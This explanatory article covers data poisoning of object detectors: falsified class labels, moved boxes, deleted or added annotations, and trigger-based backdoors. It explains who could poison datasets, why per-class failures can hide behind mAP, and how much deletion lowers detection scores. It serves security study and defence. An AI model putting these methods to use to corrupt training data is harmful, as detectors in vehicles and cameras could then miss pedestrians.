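# Data poisoning attacks on object detection models: false object presence, false bounding boxes and false class labels

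## How an object detector learns from annotated images

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding the objects in an image and naming each one. An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles (bounding boxes), each with a class name such as "person" or "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Driving systems, surveillance cameras, robots and medical imaging tools use detectors. Most detectors learn from examples. People or other software mark the objects in many thousands of images, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its boxes match the marks.

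Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training examples. An attacker who can change the annotations can train a detector to miss objects of a chosen class, put their boxes in the wrong place, or label them incorrectly. The attack's success depends on how training uses annotations to correct the network. This process is much more complicated for a detector than for an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole image.

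### Annotations

In a training dataset, a photograph of a street with two people and a car has three annotations, one per object, each consisting of a class and a box. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on detectors, represents an annotation as five values: the class, then the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one corner plus a width and a height, which specifies the same box.

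An annotation also indicates that an object exists at that spot, although no separate field records this. The training program treats everything without an annotation, such as the road, the sky or the shopfronts, as background. An annotation can therefore be wrong about the object's existence, its bounding box or its class. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) sort ordinary labelling mistakes in much the same way, into missing or spurious boxes, boxes with the wrong size or position, and wrong class names.

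COCO, the standard benchmark, has 118,000 training images with about seven annotated objects each (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*), or about 800,000 annotations in total.

### Measuring overlap

Training and testing a detector both require a measure of how closely two boxes match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

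If a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a second box of the same size sits 25 pixels to the side, the two share 75 × 200 = 15,000 square pixels and together cover 125 × 200 = 25,000. Their IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. At a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, because the shared area shrinks to 10,000 while the covered area grows to 30,000. The IoU falls to 0.75 at a shift of about 14 pixels and to 0.5 at about 33.

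### One training step in Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, and the second classifies each region and refines its box. Chan and colleagues used Faster R-CNN as one of their two test cases, and the role of the annotations is easier to see in it than in later designs.

The first stage lays reference boxes, or anchors, over the whole image. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, place nine at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels gets about 20,000 anchors, of which some 6,000 remain for training once the program has dropped those that cross the image's edge. The program then compares the anchors with the annotations:

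- An anchor counts as "object" if its IoU with any annotated box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that annotation better.
- An anchor that does not qualify as "object" counts as "background" if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3.
- Anchors in between have no effect on the training.

In the street image, the anchors that closely fit the two people and the car become examples of objects, and the thousands of anchors over road and sky become examples of background. This stage doesn't use class names yet because it only separates objects from background.

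Background anchors far outnumber object anchors, so the program uses a sample of 256 anchors per image, at most half of them objects. For each sampled anchor, the network outputs a probability that it holds an object and four numbers that shift and resize it into a better box. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that is large when these outputs are wrong. The classification part of the loss compares the probability with the anchor's label, "object" or "background". The box part, which applies only to "object" anchors, compares the four numbers with the ones that would fit the anchor exactly to the annotated box. For example, if an anchor 100 pixels wide has its centre 25 pixels to the left of the annotated centre, the correct horizontal shift is 0.25.

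The first stage removes near-duplicate proposals and passes about 2,000 per image to the second stage, which Ren and colleagues took from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). *Fast R-CNN* samples 64 proposals from each image. A quarter of them have an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box and take that box's class as their label. The others have an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 and are labelled "background". Proposals below 0.1 are not used, so with Girshick's settings a stretch of road far from any annotation enters training only through the first stage.

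For a single proposal, the loss of the second stage is

loss = −log(probability that the network gives to the proposal's label) + λ × (box error)

where λ sets the balance between the parts (Girshick uses 1) and the second term drops out for background, which has no correct box. Say a proposal over the left-hand pedestrian has the label "person". If the network gives "person" a probability of 0.7, the classification part is 0.36; if it gives 0.1, the classification part is 2.3. The box error adds up the errors in the four box numbers. It grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, a choice Girshick made so that outliers would count for less.

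The program then calculates which small change to each weight in the network would lower the loss, and makes that change. Ren and colleagues ran 80,000 such updates to train the first stage on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. They trained the two stages in turn, but found that training both together gave similar results in 25–50% less time.

Training uses each annotation in two steps. The annotation's box first determines which candidates are matched to it, usually several. The program then scores those candidates against the annotation's class and box. Poisoned annotations alter the loss through both steps.

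### One-stage and transformer detectors

One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes for the whole image in a single pass. YOLO is the best-known family of this kind. Its first version, presented in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The cell that contains the centre of an annotated box is used to predict that object, and the match is whichever of its two predictions has the higher IoU with the annotated box. The loss has separate terms for the box, the confidence that an object is present, and the class. The target confidence is the IoU with the annotation for a matched prediction and zero for every other prediction.

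The YOLO line is still in use. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that develops it, describe it in *Ultralytics YOLO26* as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Their version trains two output layers side by side. The first pairs each annotation with up to ten candidates, and the second pairs it with exactly one.

Transformer detectors match predictions with annotations differently. The first of them, Carion and colleagues' DETR, outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than an image normally has objects. The training program finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions with annotations that has the best total score, and trains every unpaired prediction to output "no object". In the street image, it pairs three predictions and trains all the others to output "no object". A pair's score depends on the box and on the probability that the prediction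 gives to the annotated class. Changing an annotation's class name can therefore change which prediction DETR pairs with it, but not the match in Faster R-CNN, which depends on overlap alone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DINO*, a successor to DETR, also feed distorted copies of each annotated box into the network during training. The network is trained to restore the slightly distorted copies to the annotated box and to label the more distorted ones "no object". DINO reached 63.3 on COCO's main accuracy score, a record at the time. Detectors of this type were slow at first, but Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, passed 60 on the same score with a real-time detector, which they believe is a first.

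All of these designs have to keep background from outweighing the objects in training. Faster R-CNN samples its anchors, the first YOLO halves the weight of the confidence loss on boxes without an object, and DETR divides the classification loss for "no object" by ten. These choices matter for poisoning because they determine how strongly a network learns from an unannotated object.

### From predictions to an accuracy score

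A trained detector gives each box a confidence score. In Fast R-CNN, this is the probability of the class, while the first YOLO multiplies the class probability by the confidence that the box contains an object and fits it. The user sets a threshold and ignores boxes that score below it. Chan and colleagues display only boxes that score above 0.5. A pedestrian can therefore be missing from the output even though the detector still produces a box there with a score of 0.3.

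Most detectors also produce several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Girshick runs it separately for each class, so a "person" box and a "car" box around the same object can both survive. DETR and the one-to-one output layer of YOLO26 were designed to work without this step.

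Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on annotated test images. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision (AP) measures accuracy for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve.

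Suppose the street image is the whole test set, and the detector returns three "person" boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, one around a lamp post with 0.6, and a correct one with 0.4. Accepting only the first box finds half of the people, at a precision of 100%. Finding the other half requires accepting all three boxes, which lowers precision to 67%. The AP for "person" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83.

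Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Papers that use COCO often call this mean "AP", as Robinson and colleagues do. PASCAL VOC uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas COCO's main score averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This averaging rewards better localisation, as Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) notes. A detector that placed every 100-pixel-wide box 25 pixels too far to one side would lose nothing at a threshold of 0.5 but would score zero at 0.75.

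mAP is a poor alarm for an attack on a single class. COCO has 80 classes. If the AP for one of them falls from 0.60 to zero and the others stay put, mAP drops by 0.0075, less than one point on the usual scale of 100. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC the drop is three points. Studies of poisoning therefore need to report the AP of the attacked class, or an attack success rate, meaning the share of attacked objects on which the intended error occurs. Definitions of that rate differ from paper to paper.

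### The vocabulary of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, so the model is already compromised when it is deployed. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model intact and alters its inputs after deployment, for example by changing a stop sign so that a vision system classifies it as a speed-limit sign. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

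Dirty-label poisoning falsifies annotations, with or without changes to the images. Clean-label poisoning alters only the images and leaves the annotations correct, so a reviewer who compares the boxes and class names with the images will find no errors. The three attacks named at the start change only the annotations, so they are dirty-label attacks.

Poisoning can affect a detector all the time or only when a trigger is present. A trigger is a pattern, object or arrangement that activates an error the model has learned, and an attack that relies on one is a backdoor attack. For example, the attacker might add a small printed pattern to some training images and delete the annotations of the people next to it. The trained detector then finds people as usual but misses those beside the pattern. The attacker has to influence both the training data and the scene in front of the camera, and NIST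 notes that, among the attacks in the literature, only backdoor attacks need control of both.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has changed, and it depends on whether one counts images or objects. Chan and colleagues count images. In a dataset with seven objects per image, an attacker who falsifies one annotation in every tenth image has poisoned 10% of the images but only about 1.4% of the objects.

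### Federated averaging

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model by keeping their images and annotations to themselves and sending only model updates to a central server. The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), and a recent survey of the field, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), describes it in nearly the same form. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data for one or more passes and returns the changed weights. The server then averages these weights in proportion to each client's number of training examples, so a client with 600 of the round's 6,000 examples contributes a tenth of the new model. Because the server never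 receives the images or annotations, it cannot check whether a client's boxes and class names are right.

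## Who can poison the annotations, and what they can change

In federated learning, only the client sees its own annotations. Most detectors, however, are trained on a centralized dataset, and an attacker has to get false annotations past whoever checks it. The difficulty depends mostly on the attacker's role.

### Access to the annotations

Annotating a dataset takes so much work that developers often pay outsiders to do it. *TransCAB* (2022), a study of backdoor attacks on detectors, gives the example of FLIC, a benchmark with pictures of people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, annotated the images. The curators then went through them by hand and rejected some, for instance if the person was hidden or turned well away from the camera. Because those reasons concern the photographs, they would not stop a worker who drew careless or dishonest boxes on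 good ones.

*TransCAB* also lists volunteers who contribute images, malicious insiders, and strangers who put images on the web for a crawler to collect. Attackers who use the web control the images but usually not the annotations, which crowdworkers add later, so this route suits clean-label poisoning better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add people who publish datasets, users of self-driving cars who supply data, and employees of companies that train models for customers.

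A dataset's publisher has the most freedom, because they can falsify any annotation and the errors reach everyone who downloads the files. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that military developers have also begun to rely on open datasets and pretrained models, because building everything themselves takes too long or is impossible. Liezenga and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, assume that in most cases nobody inspects a large open dataset in full. That seems right for a dataset the size of COCO. One person spending ten seconds on each of its 800,000 annotations would need about 2,200 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

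A contractor who only annotates can change less. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes this attacker, who can edit annotations but can't alter or add images or influence the training. The trigger in its backdoor attack is a person holding an umbrella overhead, so the attacker depends on how many such scenes the dataset already contains. Zhao and colleagues found them in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, and the attack works only above 0.9%. Class-wide poisoning doesn't depend on such scenes, because it can use any image that shows the victim class.

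The relevant measure for class-wide poisoning is the share of the victim class's annotations that the attacker writes. A contractor who annotates a random 5% of the images annotates about 5% of the people in the dataset. If the developer instead divides the work by class and assigns "person" to that contractor, the contractor annotates 100% of them.

*Perception Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Chow and Liu, 2021) introduced the three attacks, in a federated setting. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on defences, states the assumptions: the server is trustworthy, honest clients follow the procedure, and the attacker has compromised a small percentage of the clients, on which they can change only the training data. In the experiments, 5, 10 or 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

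Whether an attacker could control that many clients depends on the size of the federation. *MPAF*, a paper on model poisoning, argues that a large share of compromised clients is unrealistic in production systems with millions of participants, and proposes injecting fake clients instead. Five per cent of a million phones is 50,000, but in a group of 20 hospitals it is one dishonest member.

### Attackers who also control the training

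Some developers outsource training as well as data. *TransCAB* distinguishes data outsourcing, where the attacker supplies data and the developer trains the detector, from model outsourcing, where the attacker trains the detector and delivers it to the developer. According to *TransCAB*, all earlier backdoor studies on detectors assumed model outsourcing.

Interpreting an attack's results requires knowing whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data. Someone who trains the model can choose the loss function, test whether the attack worked and try again before delivering the model. An attacker with access only to the data submits the false annotations once, without knowing which detector the developer will train or for how long. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a backdoor that exploits weaknesses in the detector's architecture and loss functions, instead of relying on false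 annotations as earlier attacks did.

A compromised federated client could in principle poison either the data or the model. It could send the server whatever numbers the attacker wants, which NIST counts as model poisoning. Chow and colleagues exclude this from their threat model, in which the client's unaltered software runs on false annotations and produces the harmful update. Such an attacker is weaker because they can't magnify or disguise the update, but the attack is easier because it takes little more than editing a file.

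### What the attacker needs to know

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

Chow and Liu describe their attacks as black-box and independent of the model. An annotation poisoner can work with less access than NIST's black-box attacker, since there may be no trained model to query yet. The attacker needs the list of classes and the annotation format, both of which annotators are given to do their work.

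Clean-label attackers usually need to know more about the training setup. In *TransCAB*, the annotations are correct for the image a reviewer sees, but the image becomes a different one when the training program shrinks it to the detector's input size. So the attacker has to know that size and the resizing function. Both are often easy to guess, because most developers keep the defaults.

### What the attacker wants

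Chow and Liu's attacker wants the detector to fail on the victim class but stay accurate on all the others, so that the owner doesn't notice. In the federated tests, AP fell by 27 to 66% for "person", depending on the attack, and by 2 or 3% for "car".

Class-wide poisoning fits awkwardly into NIST's scheme, which separates attacks on availability from attacks on integrity. An availability attack disrupts the whole service. An integrity attack makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and the kind NIST calls targeted poisoning concerns a few chosen samples. Class-wide poisoning affects far more than a few samples but far less than the whole service. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more convenient distinction. It calls an attack denial of service if training never reaches a reasonable accuracy, and targeted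 if the errors affect only a victim class or only inputs with a trigger, so class-wide poisoning counts as targeted.

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such an attack would go unnoticed. They argue that if a detector fails completely on one class even without a trigger, the developer will see this during extensive testing, so they study only attacks with a printed patch as the trigger. The objection is a good one if the developer tests each class separately on annotations from a trusted source. It is weaker if the developer looks mainly at mAP, which hardly changes when one class in 80 fails. It is also weaker if the same contractor annotated the test images, because if the pedestrians are missing from those annotations too, a detector that overlooks them is scored as correct.

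### The formal definitions

Chow and colleagues write the attack as a function ψ (psi) that takes a training image with its annotations and returns the same image with different ones:

ψ(x, y) = (x, y′), where fᵢ(x) = y′, y′ ≠ y, and F(x) ⋈ y′ is as large as possible

Here x is the image and y is the list of its annotations, which has a class, box and existence entry for each object. The attacker's version of the list is y′. The local model that client i trains is fᵢ, and F is the global model that the server builds from all the clients' updates. The symbol ⋈ stands for how well two sets of objects match.

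In words, the false list must differ from the true one, the client's own model must learn to reproduce the false list, and the global model's detections should match the false list as closely as possible. The attacker may not achieve the last condition, because they cannot optimise F directly. They only edit y, and training determines the result. Without federation there is only one model, so fᵢ and F are the same.

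The formula refers to a training image, but an attacker cares about images outside the training set. A detector that only memorised the false annotations would satisfy the formula and still detect pedestrians on the road.

The three entries give three attacks:

- Class-label poisoning, which Chow and Liu call Class-Poison, changes the class of victim-class objects to a target class that the attacker has picked. The boxes stay where they are.
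- Box poisoning (BBox-Poison) changes the size and position of the objects' boxes at random and leaves the class alone.
- Existence poisoning (Objn-Poison) changes the objects' existence to non-existence. In practice the attacker deletes the whole annotation.

An attacker can also do the reverse of deletion and add an annotation where there is no object. This isn't among Chow and Liu's three attacks, but it falsifies the same entry as deletion. Chan and colleagues use a version called the object generation attack, in which a trigger makes the detector report an object of the target class that isn't there. A driving system could then brake for a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

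This example uses the street image with two people and a car, with an assumed size of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Each annotation in the table has five values, which are the class and the x and y coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. The victim class is "person", and the target class is "potted plant", one of the false classes in Chow and colleagues' examples.

| Annotations | Left-hand person | Right-hand person | Car | Empty stretch of road |
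|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | person, 200, 250, 300, 450 | person, 420, 240, 520, 440 | car, 600, 280, 900, 460 | none |
| Class-label poisoning | potted plant, 200, 250, 300, 450 | potted plant, 420, 240, 520, 440 | unchanged | none |
| Box poisoning | person, 250, 300, 330, 500 | person, 380, 200, 460, 320 | unchanged | none |
| Existence poisoning by deletion | none | none | unchanged | none |
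| Existence poisoning by addition | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | person, 60, 380, 140, 560 |

The moved boxes have IoUs of 0.26 and 0.12 with the correct ones, so detections that reproduced them would count as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5.

An attacker can delete, move or relabel boxes only for people who are in the images, but can add false boxes to any image, as many as the reviewers will overlook. Unlike the other edits, class-label poisoning may also reduce accuracy on the target class, because each relabelled pedestrian becomes a false example of a potted plant. This works against the attacker, who wants every class except the victim class to stay accurate.

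Attackers can also combine edits. One of Zhao and colleagues' attacks changes a person's class label and deletes an umbrella's annotation in the same image.

Chow and Liu's definitions describe the trained detector, which misclassifies, misplaces or fails to find any object of the victim class. The definitions in *STDLens* describe changes to the data. A detector trained on a given false annotation will not necessarily make the matching error. With random boxes, for example, there is no single wrong position for the detector to learn.

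In this field, "label" can mean an object's class name alone or everything recorded about the object in the training data. Zhao and colleagues use "label poisoning" for deleted annotations as well as changed classes, but a reader who knows the term from image classification would expect only changed classes. "Class-label poisoning" is unambiguous, and "dirty-label poisoning" covers any false annotation.

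### Differences from poisoning an image classifier

Researchers first developed most poisoning attacks against image classifiers. In one of these, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of training images, for instance from "dog" to "cat". Class-label poisoning applies the same idea to one object in a scene.

The other attack leaves the labels correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to get one particular image wrong. Say the attacker wants a certain photograph of a fish to pass as a dog. They take a photograph of a dog and change its pixels so slightly that it still looks like the same dog, but so that the network's internal description of it (its features) comes close to that of the fish. The altered image x minimises

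‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the fish, b the original dog, f the network up to its last layer, and β the weight on keeping the picture unsuspicious. A human labeller calls the result a dog. A classifier trained on it learns that this region of feature space belongs to dogs, and the fish lies in that region.

Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, on about 1,800 images of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. The attack never failed partly because the layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit all of them exactly. When they retrained a whole network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and reached success rates of up to 60%.

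An annotation poisoner writes the labels without knowing anything about the model. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker with almost the opposite powers, who fully knows the model and its parameters but cannot influence the labels.

An attacker can falsify a detector's annotations in many more ways than a classifier's labels. With 80 classes, there are 79 ways to mislabel a classifier's training image, all of them the same kind of error. The street image has three objects, and for each one an attacker could choose any of 79 wrong classes or delete its annotation. Including the correct annotation, each object has 81 possibilities, so the image's annotations have 81³ − 1 = 531,440 false versions, even without moving or adding boxes. Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *AnywhereDoor*, also point to the large output space of detectors, which covers existence, boxes and classes. Liezenga and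 colleagues list misclassification, detection in the wrong place, too many detections and no detection as possible goals of an attack, and doubt that attacks on classifiers transfer directly to detectors.

Deleting an annotation has no real counterpart in ordinary classification, where the developer leaves out an image that has lost its label. If an attacker deletes a pedestrian's annotation from an object detection dataset, the image stays in the dataset and training treats the pedestrian as background.

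A poisoned detection image can also contain correct annotations, whereas a classifier's image with a flipped label has only the wrong one. In the poisoned street image, the car still has the right class and a well-fitting box, so the detector still learns about cars from it, and the annotations look mostly right to a reviewer who glances at them.

For a clean-label attacker, however, the other objects in an image are an obstacle. *TransCAB* hides a small image inside a larger one, called the carrier, and the hidden image appears when the training program shrinks the carrier. The annotations of all the bystanders, bicycles and cars in the carrier have to fit the hidden image too. The carrier must therefore be nearly identical to the hidden image, but without the person wearing the trigger. If the carrier is chosen at random, the detector generally fails to learn the backdoor, and its accuracy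 on ordinary images drops noticeably.

Success is also harder to measure for a detector, because it depends on the IoU and confidence thresholds. In *Poison Frogs*, the attack succeeds if the classifier labels the fish as a dog and fails otherwise. A fall in the victim class's AP doesn't show whether the detector missed people or found them but boxed them badly, a difference that matters to a driver.

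### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, about half of them with structured labels such as bounding boxes. Twenty-four had seen their AI systems or workflows circumvented, but only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these attacks were poisoning, and one of the two accounts is vague. In the other, employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

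That is dirty-label poisoning by annotation contractors, with a motive that most threat models leave out. But the respondent didn't say what kind of model it was, and none of the five accounts is a confirmed poisoning of a deployed object detector. Two concern image recognition in autonomous vehicles, but the researchers classed them as evasion, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

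A count like this includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. When poisoning makes a model detect one class poorly, the result looks much like the effect of too few training examples. An accident can also look like an attack. One respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" in which a badly configured filter caused a single family of malware to dominate the training data, making the new model worse than the old one.

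Respondents who thought poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not access their data. Others relied on people to check it. Keeping outsiders out does not prevent the sabotage another respondent described, because the labellers were authorised to access the dataset.

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners who could access their training data. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties had no access, and 6.6% said that the data was public. Closed data can still come from public sources. Among respondents whose data was closed, 47% used nothing from public sources, while about 17% took more than half of their training data from them. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already be poisoned.

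These numbers don't match the assumptions in the research literature. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10 and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Few respondents drew 10 to 30% of their data from public sources; most drew either very little or a great deal. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume too strong an attacker, but they also estimate that an attack needing 5% of the data would be feasible against about 41% of their respondents' models.

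Neither survey is specific to detectors, and the figures on public data don't measure what a contractor could do. For annotation poisoning, the contractor's share of the dataset may matter more, and it could be anything up to all of it.

Software developers report similar worries. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an analysis of security issues that developers raised in AI projects, counts 29 issues about data integrity. They include harmful content in training data and, in the Open-Assistant chatbot project, the possibility that untrusted machines could tamper with data. These issues are evidence that developers think about the risk, but weak evidence of how often anyone exploits it.

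### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy treats control over labels as a separate capability, which clean-label attackers lack. For a detector, it would make sense to specify which parts of the annotation an attacker controls. A worker who only assigns class names to boxes someone else drew can poison class labels but can't move or add a box, and can delete an object only if the annotation tool lets them reject a box.

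NIST points out that commonly used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that exist in cryptography. Many defences have been adopted because they seem to work in practice, and new attacks may defeat them.

*Article 15*, the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, refers to data poisoning by name. Technical safeguards for systems that the Act classes as high-risk must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The text doesn't specify these measures or how to judge whether they are good enough.

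The same article requires providers to state, in the instructions for use, a high-risk system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't require figures for each class, so a provider could state only a detector's mAP. It leaves the Commission to work with other organisations to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

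## What each change does to the detector's training

Annotations affect a detector only through the training loss, so we can work out the likely effect of each edit by finding the output that minimizes the loss when some annotations are false. We derived the formulas and numerical examples below from the standard losses. Where a point comes from a paper, we name the paper.

The derivations rest on three assumptions:

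- Training runs long enough, on enough data, to reach the lowest possible loss.
- The attacker picks a share q of the victim class's annotations at random, so the network can't tell the affected objects from the others and has to treat them alike.
- The candidates in question (anchors, proposals or predictions) fit their object well.

Real training satisfies these only roughly, so the results are limits to compare with experiments.

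### Deleting annotations

If an attacker deletes the annotation of a pedestrian who stands apart from every other annotated object, the candidate boxes that cover the pedestrian fall below the usual IoU limits for background. These limits range from 0.3 to 0.5 in the three designs that the review *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019) lists. Training therefore treats the boxes as background and, as *SparseDet* (2022) points out, wrongly penalises the detector for finding the pedestrian.

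Let s be the score that the network gives to candidates on pedestrians. Of these candidates, a share 1 − q have the label "object" and a share q have the label "background". With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the average loss is

−(1 − q) log s − q log(1 − s)

Setting the slope to zero gives s = 1 − q. If the attacker deletes 20% of the annotations, the best score for every pedestrian is 0.8, whether or not that pedestrian was annotated.

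Each annotated pedestrian pushes the network's raw output up in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the score, and each pedestrian whose annotation was deleted pushes it down in proportion to s. At a score of 0.8, each pedestrian without an annotation pushes four times as hard as an annotated one, but there are four times as many annotated ones, so the pushes balance.

A detector that displays boxes scoring above 0.5 would still find these pedestrians, but it would lose pedestrians it was already unsure about. If a blurred shape has a 60% chance of being a person, its best score falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the box disappears from the output. Average precision (AP) may not change, because it depends on the order of the scores, and multiplying every "person" score by 0.8 leaves that order unchanged. In theory, random deletion does not reduce AP for any q below 1, so any loss of AP in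 an experiment comes from something the derivation leaves out, such as limited data.

In *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) removed 10% of the annotations from PASCAL VOC at random and checked whether the detector found each object just before and just after training on its image. Detection of the unannotated objects dipped after each update. It still rose over the first five epochs (passes through the data), because the detector kept relearning to detect them from annotated examples elsewhere.

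A large network can also memorise which training objects lack an annotation, which breaks the second assumption. Chadwick and Newman note that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise exceptions later, if the false labels are in the minority. Memorising lowers the loss on the training images, but it doesn't give the network a rule it can apply to new pedestrians.

### How much the background counts

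Object and background examples rarely have equal influence. *Learning from Noisy Anchors for One-stage Object Detection* (2019) writes the classification loss with a separate weight for each. If a background example weighs w times as much as an object example, the average loss is lowest at

s = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + wq)

With q = 0.2 and w = 3, the score is 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. The score reaches 0.5 when q = 1 / (1 + w), so for w = 3 the attacker has to delete a quarter of the annotations.

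*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) explains that the first YOLO trains its confidence with a squared loss instead of cross-entropy. With targets of 1 and 0, both losses have their minimum at the same place, so the same formula applies. But YOLO's target for an object is usually below 1, which lowers the result somewhat.

| Setting | w | Score when 20% are deleted | Share to delete for a score of 0.5 |
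|---|---|---|---|
| Background errors count triple | 3 | 0.57 | 25% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.80 | 50% |
| First YOLO, weight halved | 0.5 | 0.89 | 67% |
| DETR, weight divided by ten | 0.1 | 0.98 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, first stage | about 0.04 | 0.99 | 96% |

The last row comes from random sampling. Suppose that 20 of an image's 6,000 usable anchors count as "object". The sample of 256 includes all 20, plus 236 of the other 5,980, or about 4%. An anchor on a deleted pedestrian therefore enters the loss about once every 25 passes, whereas an anchor on an annotated pedestrian enters it every time. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) also argues that random sampling makes missing annotations unlikely to do much harm in the first stage.

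The second stage is more exposed, according to the same paper, because it trains on the regions that the first stage proposes. When the first stage gives a pedestrian with a deleted annotation a score of 0.99, it still proposes that region, and the second stage can then train on it as a background example.

Whether a pedestrian whose annotation has been deleted becomes a background example depends on the implementation. Girshick requires background proposals to have an IoU of at least 0.1 with an annotated box, and *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) gives the same limit. This excludes such a pedestrian from the second stage's training if they are standing alone, but one who partly overlaps an annotated car can still become background. *SparseDet* describes the standard practice without the lower limit, and in that version the solitary pedestrian also counts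 as background. The same poisoned dataset could therefore have quite different effects on two versions of one detector.

Other detectors choose the background examples with the highest loss. *SSD* (2015), a one-stage design, keeps at most three of these for each object example. If the detector recognises a deleted pedestrian, that pedestrian has a very high loss as "background" and is among the first examples selected. This makes w close to 1 for deleted pedestrians, which is far worse for the developer than 0.04. The three-to-one ratio doesn't raise w to 3, because each candidate still counts only once and most of the selected ones lie elsewhere.

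Focal loss changes the shape of the loss as well as the weights, by reducing the influence of examples that the network already gets right. If it multiplies the object term by (1 − s)² and the background term by s², then for q = 0.2 the loss is lowest at a score of about 0.63 (solved numerically) instead of 0.8. The score still falls to 0.5 only when the attacker deletes half of the annotations.

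### Deletions marked by a trigger

These scores apply when nothing distinguishes the pedestrians whose annotations were deleted. Suppose instead that 5% of pedestrians carry a printed pattern and the attacker deletes only their annotations. A network that ignores the pattern minimises its average loss, at 0.20, by scoring every pedestrian 0.95. A network that recognises the pattern can reduce the loss to zero by scoring marked pedestrians 0 and all others 1. The best score for marked pedestrians doesn't depend on how rare they are or on w. Rarity matters only because the network needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

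The effect depends on the share of marked pedestrians whose annotations the attacker deletes. If the trigger is an ordinary object such as an umbrella, and the attacker controls a random 20% of the annotations, then 80% of the people with umbrellas keep their annotations. With equal weights, the best score for them is 0.8, the same as without a trigger. An attacker who uses a common object therefore needs to control most of the scenes that contain it, while one who adds an unusual pattern to the images has that control automatically.

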